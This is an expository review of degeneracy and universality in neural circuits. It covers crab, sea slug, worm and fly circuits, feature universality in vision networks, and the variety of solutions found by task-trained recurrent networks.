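*Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes* (Cafaro, Bernard and colleagues, 2026) examined the effects of raised potassium in more detail by simulating a single neuron of a type used to study epilepsy, rather than the crab circuit. The simulation ran 500 combinations of sodium, chloride and potassium conductances, each at 20 levels of external potassium. Some neurons that behaved alike at low potassium behaved differently at higher levels. Others went through the same sequence of activity patterns but switched patterns at different potassium levels. This second difference is easy to miss because the neurons have the same set of patterns.

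Such differences can also help researchers infer what is inside a circuit. In *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability in the Balance of Intrinsic and Synaptic Conductances*, Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020) built 7,690 model circuits, each with two neurons that inhibit each other and fire in turn. All had almost the same alternation, with the second neuron starting within 3% of a cycle of the halfway point. They then gradually raised or lowered one conductance at a time and measured how far the alternation drifted. From the pattern of strong and weak responses, they could infer something about the balance of conductances inside the circuit. Certain combinations of conductances also predicted the response to a given change even when the rest were unknown. This worked in models with known contents, and nobody can yet check it as thoroughly in an animal.

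### What keeps the variation within bounds

Simulations suggest that working settings form connected regions rather than being scattered at random among failing ones, so a circuit can survive some small changes. In the model by Cafaro and colleagues, conductance combinations that gave the same activity pattern lay next to each other in one compact group at every potassium level. That model has only three adjustable conductances, each varied by no more than a factor of two, so the working settings of larger circuits might be less neatly grouped. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2020) examines a larger model, of the pyloric circuit. It uses an artificial neural network, trained on simulations of the circuit, to estimate the full set of conductances compatible with a recorded rhythm. Two very different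 settings were joined by a continuous path along which the rhythm hardly changed, though steps off the path could destroy it.

A straight line also connected the reordered image networks of Ainsworth and colleagues, but the neural regions can be bent. Golowasch and colleagues, for example, found an L-shaped set of neurons whose average lies outside the set. So if several conductances change together, a circuit may be able to drift from one solution to a distant one without failing on the way.

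Drift is a practical matter for neurons, because their channels are proteins that wear out. A neuron replaces its channels many times over an animal's life, and it can't keep its settings simply by leaving them alone. Models of homeostatic regulation explain how a neuron could keep its activity steady all the same. They typically work like this:

1. Calcium enters the neuron when it is active, so the average calcium level is a rough measure of activity.
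2. Chemical reactions that depend on calcium respond to the gap between this level and a target.
3. The gap changes how fast the neuron makes each type of channel.
4. The new channels change the neuron's activity, and with it the calcium level.
5. The process continues until the calcium level reaches the target.

In the simplest version, each conductance follows

$$\frac{dg_i}{dt} = k_i\,(C^{*} - C)$$

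where $C$ is the calcium level, $C^{*}$ is the target and $k_i$ sets how strongly channel type $i$ responds. The rule contains no target for any single conductance.

For example, suppose that the calcium level is $C = 2g_1 - g_2$, that the target is 4, and that both conductances respond equally. A neuron that starts at (0, 0) has a calcium level of 0, so both conductances rise together until they reach (4, 4), where $C = 8 - 4 = 4$. A neuron that starts at (0, 2) ends at (6, 8), where $C = 12 - 8 = 4$. The two neurons now have the same activity with different conductances. If an injury removes half of $g_1$ from the first neuron, it is left with (2, 4) and a calcium level of 0. Regulation then restores its activity by taking it to (6, 8), not back to (4, 4).

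All the end points lie on the line $g_2 = 2g_1 - 4$, so a researcher who measured many such neurons would find the two conductances correlated. The correlations in the crab data could arise this way, without any plan that specifies the ratio. The example also explains the stress results. Suppose that warming makes each unit of $g_2$ count for 1.5 instead of 1. Before regulation has time to act, calcium falls to $8 - 6 = 2$ in the neuron at (4, 4) and to $12 - 12 = 0$ in the one at (6, 8). A researcher could not have predicted from their normal activity which one would do worse.

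Recordings fit this account but don't prove it. In the mapping study's recordings from 346 crabs under normal conditions, every measure of the rhythm varied more between animals than within one animal over time, as expected if each animal regulates its circuit around its own values. But slow growth and stable proteins could also produce some of that steadiness. And a neuron that regulates its average calcium level controls only one quantity, which doesn't by itself guarantee that the whole circuit fires in the right order or keeps working at high temperatures.

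### Do synapses or cells matter more?

Many theories of learning assume that circuits change mainly through the strength of their synapses. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, published in 2025, compared the effects of changing synapses with those of changing intrinsic conductances, which are the conductances inside neurons. The study used a search algorithm to produce 100 versions of the three-cell pyloric model, which had similar rhythms but widely differing values for their 27 intrinsic conductances and seven synapses. It then changed either all the intrinsic conductances or all the synapses by random amounts, up to removing or doubling each one, and counted how often the rhythm survived.

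In all 100 models, the rhythm survived changes to the synapses more often than changes of the same relative size to the neurons' own conductances. Some models were more sensitive than others. In a typical failure, the LP neuron lost sodium conductance, gained potassium conductance and stopped spiking. When the synapses changed, the rhythm could slow down or shift its timing a little and still count as pyloric.

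Part of the gap may come from the design, because the circuit has more chances to fail when 27 settings change at once than when seven do. In a fairer comparison, the study varied settings two at a time in two of the models, and the synapses again had more room to change. The synapses in this circuit are also all inhibitory, and strengthening an inhibitory synapse has less and less effect once it holds the receiving neuron near its lowest voltage. The researchers note that a circuit dominated by excitation might behave differently.

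What a circuit needs also depends on where its rhythm comes from. The pyloric rhythm has a pacemaker that bursts on its own, so the pacemaker's conductances must stay in balance. A second circuit in the same ganglion drives the crab's gastric mill, a set of internal teeth. *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits* explains that this slower rhythm arises from interactions between neurons, so it mainly needs strong enough synapses and neurons that can spike. The finding about synapses is therefore good evidence about circuits with pacemakers, but much weaker evidence about nervous systems in general.

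### Sea slugs with different wiring

The crabs differ in the strengths of their neural connections, but which neurons connect to which is largely the same. The sea slugs *Melibe leonina* and *Dendronotus iris* both swim by bending their bodies from side to side, and researchers can identify corresponding neurons in the two species. *Artificial Synaptic Rewiring Demonstrates that Distinct Neural Circuit Configurations Underlie Homologous Behaviors* (Sakurai and Katz, 2017) showed that which of these neurons connect to which differs between the species.

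They also tested whether the difference in wiring had real effects. They used a drug to block natural synapses in one species, which stopped the swimming rhythm. Then they used a computer to read each neuron's voltage and inject the current that a synapse would have produced, with the artificial synapses arranged as in the other species. The rhythm returned, so one set of neurons can produce this behavior with either wiring. For the universality debate, this means that shared parts and shared behavior are not enough to infer a shared circuit, since the two slug species have both but are wired differently.

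### How much wiring recurs

Complete wiring maps, or connectomes, let researchers count how many connections two animals share. An adult hermaphrodite of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers can identify each of them by name in every animal. *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation* (Witvliet et al., 2021) mapped the brains of eight genetically identical worms of different ages and still found enough differences in the connections to make each brain partly unique. The connections that varied tended to be weak.

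The fruit fly shows a similar division. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel et al., 2024) compared a map of one fly's whole brain with a partial map of another's. A connection made of more than ten synapses had a better than 90% chance of appearing in both brains. Weaker connections were less reliable, so the share of wiring that repeats depends heavily on how weak a connection can be and still be counted. The number of synapses in a connection also varied considerably, even between the left and right sides of one brain. About a third of the cell types proposed from the partial map could not be identified reliably in the whole-brain map.

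These animals have much more in common than two artificial networks trained from different seeds do. A shared genome guides the growth of both worms, giving each neuron its type and many of its partners before experience has any effect. The two networks share an architecture, but their starting weights are random. The recurring connections in worms and flies show that evolution and development can reproduce a circuit closely, but not that learning alone would arrive at the same circuit.

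### The same dynamics from different connections

In larger brains, researchers can't identify single neurons across animals, and they often summarize the activity of a whole population with a few variables. The summary may be the same for circuits with different connections. Consider four neurons whose activities $r_i$ follow

$$\frac{dr_i}{dt} = -r_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\,r_j, \qquad J_{ij} = a_i a_j + b_i b_j$$

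and summarize them with two numbers, $x = \sum_i a_i r_i$ and $y = \sum_i b_i r_i$. Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ describe how neuron $i$ takes part in each. Multiplying the first equation by $a_i$ and adding up over the neurons gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \Big(\sum_i a_i^2\Big)x + \Big(\sum_i a_i b_i\Big)y$$

and $y$ follows a matching equation. In one circuit, let the four pairs $(a_i, b_i)$ be (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which are evenly spaced around a ring. In another, let them be (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), which form two groups. Both have $\sum a_i^2 = \sum b_i^2 = 2$ and $\sum a_i b_i = 0$, so $x$ and $y$ obey exactly the same equations. But the neurons on opposite sides of the ring inhibit each other, while the second circuit has no inhibitory connections between neurons at all.

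*Linking neural manifolds to circuit structure in recurrent networks* (Pezon, Schmutz and Gerstner, 2026) developed this idea for networks of spiking neurons. Circuits with fundamentally different structures can produce equivalent low-dimensional dynamics, but the structure still limits which dynamics are possible and how the properties of single neurons are distributed. In the example above, a plot of the pairs $(a_i, b_i)$ would show a ring in one circuit and two clusters in the other. A commentary on the work, *Finding clues to circuit structure in population dynamics and single-neuron selectivity* (2026), notes that the models cover the range from orderly to fully random arrangements.

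An earlier conference abstract, *Linking Neural Manifolds to Circuit Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Pezon, 2024), describes a way to recover the structure by comparing the activity of single neurons. The method worked on artificial data from several networks that performed one simple task, and it could detect even structure unrelated to the task. It is harder to say whether it would work on recordings from a real brain, where researchers see only a fraction of the neurons and don't know the true wiring.

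## Vision networks and the claim of universality, 2015 to 2026

Shared genes explain much of the wiring that recurs in worms and flies. Artificial networks allow a cleaner test, because researchers can keep the architecture and training data fixed and change only the random seed. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) used different seeds to train four networks on ImageNet, all with nearly the same architecture as the image classifier AlexNet. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%.

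### Which units have partners

The first five layers of AlexNet are convolutional, so each unit is a small filter that the network applies at every position in the image. Li and colleagues correlated every unit in one network with every unit in the same layer of another, using the activations at many positions in many images. They then paired the units in two ways. The first was the one-to-one matching described earlier, in which every unit has a different partner. The second paired each unit with its most strongly correlated counterpart, even if that counterpart was already paired with another unit.

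In the first layer, the two methods mostly produced the same pairs, and the units in the best pairs were nearly identical, with correlations close to 1. Where the methods disagreed, the one-to-one match was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may use six units for something that the other covers with five, so one-to-one matching pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated unit.

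Many units had no good counterpart at all, especially in the middle of the network:

| Convolutional layer | Units | Share with no counterpart above a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

A unit with no single match in another network may still match a group of units there. Li and colleagues predicted each unit of one network as a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the second layer, each prediction used 2.5 units on average, and the error was 0.392, compared with 0.372 when the prediction could use all 256 units without the penalty. In the first layer, each prediction used 4.7 units on average, and the error was 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. So in the early layers, small groups of units in the two networks often carry the same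 information but divide it up differently.

The method worked poorly in layers 3 to 5, and Li and colleagues could not say why. The networks may have learned different things there, or the fitting procedure may have failed. Their figures give some reason to suspect the fitting. In layer 4 the error was 0.478 without a penalty and 0.423 with a mild one, even though the prediction without a penalty could have used the same weights.

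The 92% in the table may therefore overstate the share of layer 4 features that are unique to one network. If the other network spreads a unit's feature evenly over five uncorrelated units, as with the rotated activations described earlier, the unit would have a correlation of only 0.45 with each of them and so count as unmatched. The result still rules out a simple version of strong universality, in which separately trained networks contain the same units in a different order. Li and colleagues concluded that networks reliably learn some features but not others, and that even when groups of units cover the same small space, the individual units differ.

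### The universality claim in "Zoom In"

Five years later, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a claim about circuits. The essay made three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks: that features are their basic units, that weights connect features into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks" (the universality claim).

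Olah and colleagues thought that matching units by correlation could not settle the question. A unit that detects fur and a unit that detects a dog's body may correlate strongly because they are often active on the same images. Showing that a feature is universal would require establishing what the unit detects in each network. Showing that a circuit is universal would also require finding the matching features in several layers of each network and checking that similar weights connect them.

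Their main example was the curve detector. In an early layer of InceptionV1, another image classifier, some units respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to curves in one orientation, and together the units cover all orientations.

The network builds these units mostly from simpler curve detectors and line detectors in earlier layers. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each simple curve detector to each later curve detector, with one weight for each nearby position. If the two detectors prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form the shape of the curve. If they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

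In a simplified version, the later unit takes input from five positions along its curve, with a weight of 1 for simple detectors of the same orientation and −1 for those of the opposite orientation. A full curve in the right orientation activates the same-orientation detectors at all five positions, for a total of 5. A fragment that covers two positions gives 2. A curve that bends the other way activates the opposite-orientation detectors and gives −5, which ReLU turns into 0.

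Olah and colleagues had strong evidence for this account within InceptionV1. When they generated images to activate the units as much as possible, the images showed curves. They also tested the units on artificial curves, rotated images to see which unit took over, and traced how later layers used the output. They then set the weights by hand according to their explanation, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals. They did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

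There was less evidence from other networks. Olah and colleagues showed curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which differ considerably in design. In the same four networks they showed high-low frequency detectors, which respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other is smooth. These units seem to help find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. They are more persuasive than curve detectors in one respect, because the researchers had not expected them and so were less likely to have found them by looking for something familiar.

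Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scene images, instead of ImageNet. A follow-up article, *Curve Detectors*, reports curve-detecting neurons in every vision model the team had explored in detail.

Still, Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality "anecdotal." They had compared only a couple of features from the early layers, where agreement is least surprising because researchers already accepted that the first layer of most image networks learns similar filters for edges and stripes. They also left open whether these features were typical. They had read the curve circuit from the weights of InceptionV1 but did not show that the other networks build their curve detectors the same way. This matters because corresponding neurons can be wired differently, as they are in the two sea slug species.

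### A periodic table or a few case studies

If universality holds in its strongest form, Olah and colleagues write, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it to look up what the parts of a new network do. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few models of particular importance to society, study each one separately, and hope that these models stop changing every year. Between these extremes, some lessons would carry over to new models, while others would have to be learned again each time.

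Olah and colleagues thought universality was probably true, but that research on circuits could continue even if it were false. In their analogy to biology, if every species had completely unrelated organs, anatomists would probably study only humans and a few domestic animals.

The same year, Mehrer and colleagues published *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, which gives more support to the middle scenario. They trained image networks that differed only in their starting weights. The networks classified images about equally well, but their representations differed substantially in the middle and later layers. They differed mainly in how they arranged individual images within a category, and less in how they placed the categories relative to each other. Two networks might agree that dogs are closer to cats than to trucks, for example, but disagree about which dogs resemble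 each other. Mehrer and colleagues therefore advised neuroscientists who use networks as models of the brain to draw conclusions from groups of networks instead of single ones.

The result from Mehrer and colleagues is compatible with the evidence in *Zoom In*. Olah and colleagues examined specific features in early layers, while the differences between seeds were largest in later layers. Mehrer and colleagues compared whole patterns of similarity between images, so their method could find a large difference even if both networks contained the same curve detectors.

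### Measuring universality in 162 models

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison, covering 162 vision models. They included convolutional networks, transformers and other designs, trained on many different tasks and datasets, and one untrained baseline. The images were 22,248 photographs from the THINGS database, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object.

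Comparing single units would have made little sense across such different designs. Mahner and colleagues instead extracted 50 "dimensions" from each model, which are patterns of similarity among the images. One dimension might have high values for pictures of animals, and another for red objects. They then measured how often each dimension recurs:

1. They recorded each model's activations in its penultimate layer, the last one before the output.
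2. They calculated the similarity of every two images as $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between their activations and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Two images with identical activations have a similarity of 1, and two images at a distance of $\sigma$ have a similarity of 0.61.
3. They approximated the resulting table $S$ by a product $WW^{\top}$, where $W$ has a row for each image, a column for each dimension and no negative entries. Each column shows how strongly every image belongs to one dimension.
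4. For every pair of models, they matched the 50 columns of one to the 50 columns of the other, one to one, and scored each match by its squared cosine.
5. They corrected each score for chance agreement and averaged it over the other 161 models. The average is the dimension's universality.

Suppose that a dimension has the values (2, 1, 0, 0) for four images in model A, and its match in model B has (1, 2, 0, 0). The squared cosine is 4² / (5 × 5) = 0.64. Since no entry is negative, even unrelated dimensions get a score above zero. Mahner and colleagues therefore shuffled the images of one model 1,000 times and took the score that only 5% of the shuffled versions exceeded. If this threshold is $a$ and the original score is $s$, the corrected score is

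$$\frac{s-a}{1-a}$$

or zero if $s$ is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the score in the example becomes 0.54/0.9 = 0.6.

Universality across all 8,100 dimensions ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54, with a median of 0.22. Repeating the extraction on the same model with the same activations gave a median agreement of only 0.84, so a score of 1 was not realistic, but even the most universal dimension reached only 64% of 0.84. In 80% of the models, at least one dimension scored in the top quarter and at least one in the bottom quarter.

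The average doesn't show how the agreement is distributed. A dimension has a universality of 0.2 if it matches at 0.8 in a quarter of the models and at 0 in the rest, which would suggest several families of models with different solutions. It also has a universality of 0.2 if it matches at about 0.2 in every model, which would suggest one loose solution that they all share.

### What the models share

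For 1,059 of the dimensions, Mahner and colleagues asked people what the images with the highest values had in common. People found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. In 80% of the most universal ones, they saw a shared kind of object, with or without a shared appearance.

A calculation that didn't depend on human judgment gave a similar result. For the most universal tenth of the dimensions, about 78% of the variation was between object categories, while for the least universal tenth, about 71% was between images of the same category. Mehrer and colleagues had found the same pattern in networks trained from different random seeds, which agreed more on categories than on the images within them.

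This finding may be consistent with the earlier work, which found the best agreement on simple visual features such as curves. Mahner and colleagues mainly examined the penultimate layer, where a classifier has to separate kinds of object. Visual details that remain there may differ between models even if the early layers detect the same curves. When they repeated the analysis at three earlier depths, the more universal dimensions were again easier to interpret, but in the earlier layers they were less related to kinds of object.

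The dimensions that recur across models are not necessarily the ones that matter most within a model. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the model's similarity table. The loss was almost unrelated to the dimension's universality, with a median correlation of 0.08 within models. A periodic table that listed only the shared dimensions would therefore be incomplete for every model, even if each entry were correct, because it would leave out much of what distinguishes one image from another in that model.

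### Training, architecture and chance

Models could agree because of their architecture, their training or both. Mahner and colleagues report that random noise, raw image pixels and untrained networks all scored near the bottom of the scale. This shows that training produces most of the structure the trained models share.

An untrained network could score close to zero and still closely resemble other untrained networks, because the score measures agreement with a collection in which nearly every model is trained. Some resemblance is likely. A convolutional network with random weights still combines neighboring pixels and applies the same filters across the whole image, so two pictures with similar colors and layout will tend to produce similar activations whatever the seed. Because architecture alone can create shared structure, a researcher who wants to know how much agreement between two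 trained networks comes from learning should also compare untrained copies of the same two designs.

In 64 models trained on the same ImageNet task, the type of architecture accounted for an estimated 7% of the variation in universality, which was not statistically significant. Universality also had almost no correlation with accuracy or with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

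The training task mattered more. Mahner and colleagues compared 25 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks, such as removing noise, estimating depth or naming objects. All scored low, with group averages between 0.05 and 0.12. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes scored highest, and the type of task accounted for an estimated 60% of the variation. In another comparison, a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, while networks trained on varied objects scored just over 0.10.

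Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains universality, which their evidence supports well for architecture but less well for training. Several of their comparisons involved about ten models, too few to rule out a sizable effect. Most of the 162 models learned from photographs of things people find worth photographing, often in order to name them, and the researchers acknowledge a bias toward tasks that are useful to humans. The agreement on kinds of object may therefore depend on this common background, and networks trained for very different purposes might agree on something else or on very little.

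The study also provides little evidence about the effect of random seeds, because it compared different models rather than repeated training runs of one model. Its figure of 0.84 for agreement within a model comes from repeating the mathematical extraction on the same trained model. Mahner and colleagues note that the figure would probably be lower if they had retrained each model.

### The link to brains

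*Zoom In* raised the possibility that biological and artificial networks learn similar features. Researchers already believed that brains contain curve detectors, and some neuroscientists suggested to Olah and colleagues that brains might also contain high-low frequency detectors. Discovering a feature in an artificial network first and in an animal afterwards would be very strong evidence for universality.

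Mahner and colleagues used each model's dimensions to predict activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region that responds to objects, in two macaques. Models with higher average universality predicted this activity better (r = 0.74). They also better predicted which of three objects a person would pick as the odd one out (r = 0.76).

Part of this connection could arise because models trained on narrow tasks, such as removing noise, have low universality and may also be poor models of how a monkey or a person sees objects. Mahner and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test by splitting each model's dimensions into a more universal and a less universal half. The more universal half predicted brain activity significantly better, and it predicted the human choices with 42% accuracy, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. The connection therefore holds within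 models, though the advantage is modest.

Universality rose in eight of nine models that had received extra training to make them agree with human similarity judgments. This fits the view that brains and vision models pick up some of the same structure from the visual world. But the tests concern activity patterns and behavior, and a model can predict a neuron's activity without having a similar circuit.

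### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, lists universality among the field's core hypotheses. It groups universality with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, the representations in different models become more alike as the models grow, even when one model processes images and another text. Huh and colleagues suggested that the models are approaching a shared statistical picture of reality, and named the idea after Plato's theory of an ideal reality behind appearances.

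Their main measure compares nearest neighbors. For each item in a dataset, a researcher lists the $k$ items closest to it in model A and the $k$ closest in model B. The score is the share of items that appear on both lists, averaged over the dataset. If each list has 10 items and 3 appear on both, the score for that item is 0.3. With 1,000 items in the dataset, two random lists of 10 would share about 1% of their items. The measure can also compare a vision model with a language model, because the vision model can process pictures while the language model processes their captions.

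The most damaging criticism concerns the claim about size. In 2026, Gröger and colleagues re-examined the hypothesis and argued, as Mahner and colleagues summarize it, that a model's width and depth can inflate similarity scores. Width can do so when units far outnumber inputs, as it does with CKA. Depth can do so when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 10-layer models offer 100 pairs, while two 40-layer models offer 1,600, so the larger models have more chances of a high score by luck. If larger models score higher for these reasons, a rising score doesn't show that their representations are converging.

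On this account, the agreement that remains is mainly about local neighborhoods. Two models may both place a photograph of a spaniel next to other spaniels but place dogs at different distances from boats or buildings. Part of the hypothesis survives, since Huh and colleagues had measured neighbors, but this is a much weaker result than a shared picture of reality. The 162 vision models also show no sign of converging with size, as their universality was almost unrelated to their number of parameters. That comparison used a different measure and only vision models, so it doesn't test the claim about images and text.

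Two other objections date from 2025. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found that vision and language models seem to align only when images and text share enough information, which limits how far the hypothesis can extend beyond well-captioned pictures. Kumar and colleagues argued that networks can behave alike while their internal representations are very different, which is degeneracy in the biologists' sense.

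## Recurrent networks trained on laboratory tasks, 2019 to 2025

Image classifiers process each picture separately, but many laboratory tasks for animals unfold over time. An animal may receive two stimuli a few seconds apart and have to report which was stronger, so it needs to remember the first one. Neuroscientists model such tasks with recurrent neural networks (RNNs), in which the activations at one moment feed into the activations at the next. The simplest kind follows the rule

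$$h_t=\tanh(W_h h_{t-1}+W_x x_t+b)$$

Here $h_t$ lists the units' activations at step $t$, $x_t$ is the input, $W_h$ and $W_x$ hold the weights from the other units and from the input, and $b$ holds the biases. The tanh function keeps every activation between −1 and 1.

Researchers can record only some of an animal's neurons, but they can read every activation and weight in an RNN. They therefore train an RNN on the animal's task, work out how it solves the task, and treat the answer as a hypothesis about how the brain does it. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that this work has traditionally focused on a single trained network, which assumes that other networks trained on the same task would turn out alike. If they turn out differently, the hypothesis may apply only to the network trained from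 that particular random seed.

### Fixed points in a one-bit memory

To compare how RNNs solve a task, researchers often look for fixed points, which are states that the update rule leaves unchanged. Suppose that a network has to remember whether the last pulse it received was +1 or −1. One unit is enough:

$$h_t=\tanh(2h_{t-1}+3x_t)$$

Between pulses the input is zero, so the unit repeatedly doubles its activation and applies tanh. An activation of 0.1 goes to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and settles at 0.96, which is a fixed point because tanh(2 × 0.96) = 0.96. The other two fixed points are −0.96 and 0.

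The points at 0.96 and −0.96 are stable. If noise moves the unit slightly from one of them, the error shrinks to about a sixth at every step. The point at 0 is unstable, because a small error there doubles at every step. A pulse of −1 takes the unit from 0.96 to tanh(1.92 − 3) = −0.79. This is below 0, so the unit settles at −0.96 and has stored the new bit.

Lowering the recurrent weight from 2 to 1.5 moves the stable points to 0.86 and −0.86, but there are still two of them, with an unstable point in between. This changes the geometry of the activity but not its topology, meaning the arrangement of fixed points and the routes between them.

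In larger networks, researchers search for fixed points numerically. They usually include states that drift so slowly that they hardly move during a trial.

### Shared fixed points in different geometries

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They used four RNN designs, two activation functions (tanh and ReLU), three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, with 30 random seeds for each of the 96 combinations. One design was the plain RNN above, and the other three had gates, which control how much of its old state a network keeps.

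| Task | What the network has to do | Typical fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| Three-bit memory | Report the last pulse on each of three inputs | Eight stable points, one for each combination of bits, with unstable points that route activity between them |
| Sine wave | Produce a wave at the frequency that the input specifies | One for each frequency, with the activity circling around it |
| Selective integration | Add up one noisy input and ignore another | A line of nearly fixed points, along which the running total moves |

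The geometry of the activity differed systematically between designs and between activation functions. Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured it mainly with SVCCA, which discards directions with little variance and then finds the combinations of units in two networks that correlate best. CKA gave similar groupings. In one example, a trained tanh network had a higher SVCCA similarity to an untrained tanh network than to a trained ReLU network, so the score reflected the activation function more than the learned solution.

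The topology varied much less. For the three-bit memory, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network slightly away from each of its fixed points 100 times and recorded where the activity went. The resulting transition maps were very similar across all the designs. The designs were less alike in selective integration, where the arrangement of fixed points depended on the activation function. The plain RNN also stored the running total along a single direction of its activity, while the gated designs spread it over many.

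The comparison required networks to have the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded those with an unusual number. They discarded less than 10% of the networks in the three-bit task, but those were the ones most likely to have solved it differently. The study is therefore good evidence that most networks share a typical solution, but not that all of them do.

### One task, several types of solution

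Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They trained 400 plain RNNs on each of three tasks involving memory or timing. In one task, the network had to compare the strengths of two pulses separated by a delay. Some networks remembered the first pulse by settling near a slow point and others by circling in a loop, with a different point or loop for each strength. Both methods worked on the training data, even though the second pulse could arrive at any stage of the loop.

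In another task, networks received two pulses and then had to wait as long as the gap between them before responding. One network timed the gap and the wait with the same path of activity, while another used a separate path for each.

Longer delays and stronger pulses than those used in training made the differences visible in the output. In the comparison task, for example, the response of a network that used loops began to oscillate. Warming the crab's stomach circuit had exposed hidden differences in a similar way. Turner and colleagues then simulated every network for a long time and condensed its behavior into a small diagram of states and transitions. The 400 networks for each task produced only a handful of distinct diagrams. This fits weak universality, as do some later results on networks that learn arithmetic.

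Turner and colleagues suggest that they found more variety than the 2019 study because they chose different tasks and tested the networks on unexpected inputs. The choice of task probably matters a great deal. A three-bit memory has to hold any of eight combinations for an unpredictable time, and eight stable points are a natural way to do that, whereas a network that has to remember something for only 24 steps can use any mechanism that lasts that long.

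### The contravariance principle

If the task determines how much networks vary, researchers might predict which tasks produce similar networks. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) describe the possible networks as a landscape, with height representing performance. Networks that perform well must have similar features if the landscape has only one peak, but if it has many distant peaks, the solution that training or evolution finds depends mostly on chance events in its history.

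Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* defines task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. For instance, far fewer networks can sort photographs into 1,000 categories than can tell two simple shapes apart on a gray background. They therefore expect two systems that succeed at a difficult task to be alike in the ways that matter for the task. They advise neuroscientists to study realistic, demanding tasks because simplified ones may have many unrelated solutions.

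The principle is only partly a tautology, although Cao and Yamins call it one. By their definition, a harder task can't have more solutions than an easier one, but the remaining solutions may be farther apart. Suppose the whole numbers from 0 to 10 all solve an easy task, and only 0 and 10 solve a harder one. The number of solutions falls from eleven to two, but the average distance between them rises from 4 to 10. Whether harder tasks make trained networks more alike is therefore an empirical question.

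### Measuring degeneracy in 3,400 networks

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested whether networks trained on the same task reach the same solution. They trained 3,400 networks in 68 experiments of 50 networks each. Within each experiment, the networks differed only in their random starting weights, and training stopped soon after they reached a set error, so they performed about equally well.

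The networks were trained on four tasks: remembering several bits, comparing two pulses after a delay, producing sine waves, and path integration, which means tracking position from speed and direction. Producing sine waves resembles what rhythm-generating circuits such as the pyloric circuit do.

Huang and colleagues measured the differences between networks at three levels.

To measure how much the networks differed in behavior, they doubled the delay in the comparison task and the trial length in the other tasks, calculated each network's error, and took the standard deviation of these errors across the 50 networks. This measure can miss real differences. If the correct output is 0, a network that outputs 1 and a network that outputs −1 have the same squared error, so the measure doesn't distinguish them.

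**Dynamics.** For each network, they fitted a matrix $A$ that predicts the next state of the activity from the current and recent states. The distance between two networks is

$$d(A_1,A_2)=\min_{C}\lVert A_1-CA_2C^{-1}\rVert_F$$

where $C$ can be any rotation or reflection. If the activity of two networks circles at the same speed in different planes, the distance is close to zero. If it circles at different speeds, no rotation can remove the difference. As a check, Huang and colleagues split the recordings from single networks in half and compared the halves. Those distances were on average about a tenth of the distances between networks.

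**Weights.** They compared the recurrent weights of two networks after reordering the units of one to match the other as closely as possible:

$$d(W_1,W_2)=\min_{P}\lVert W_1-P^{\top}W_2P\rVert_F$$

where $P$ is a permutation matrix.

They then varied four factors and measured how each one affected the agreement between networks:

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behavior on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
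| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Stronger regularization | More alike | More alike | More alike |

### Harder tasks and stronger feature learning

Huang and colleagues made the tasks harder. They added channels, so that a network had to remember up to 32 bits instead of three. In the comparison task, they also lengthened the delay or required the network to report how much the pulses differed as well as which was stronger. Each change made the networks' dynamics more alike and their weights less alike. The same pattern appeared when they trained gated networks to produce sine waves and plain RNNs to predict a chaotic system.

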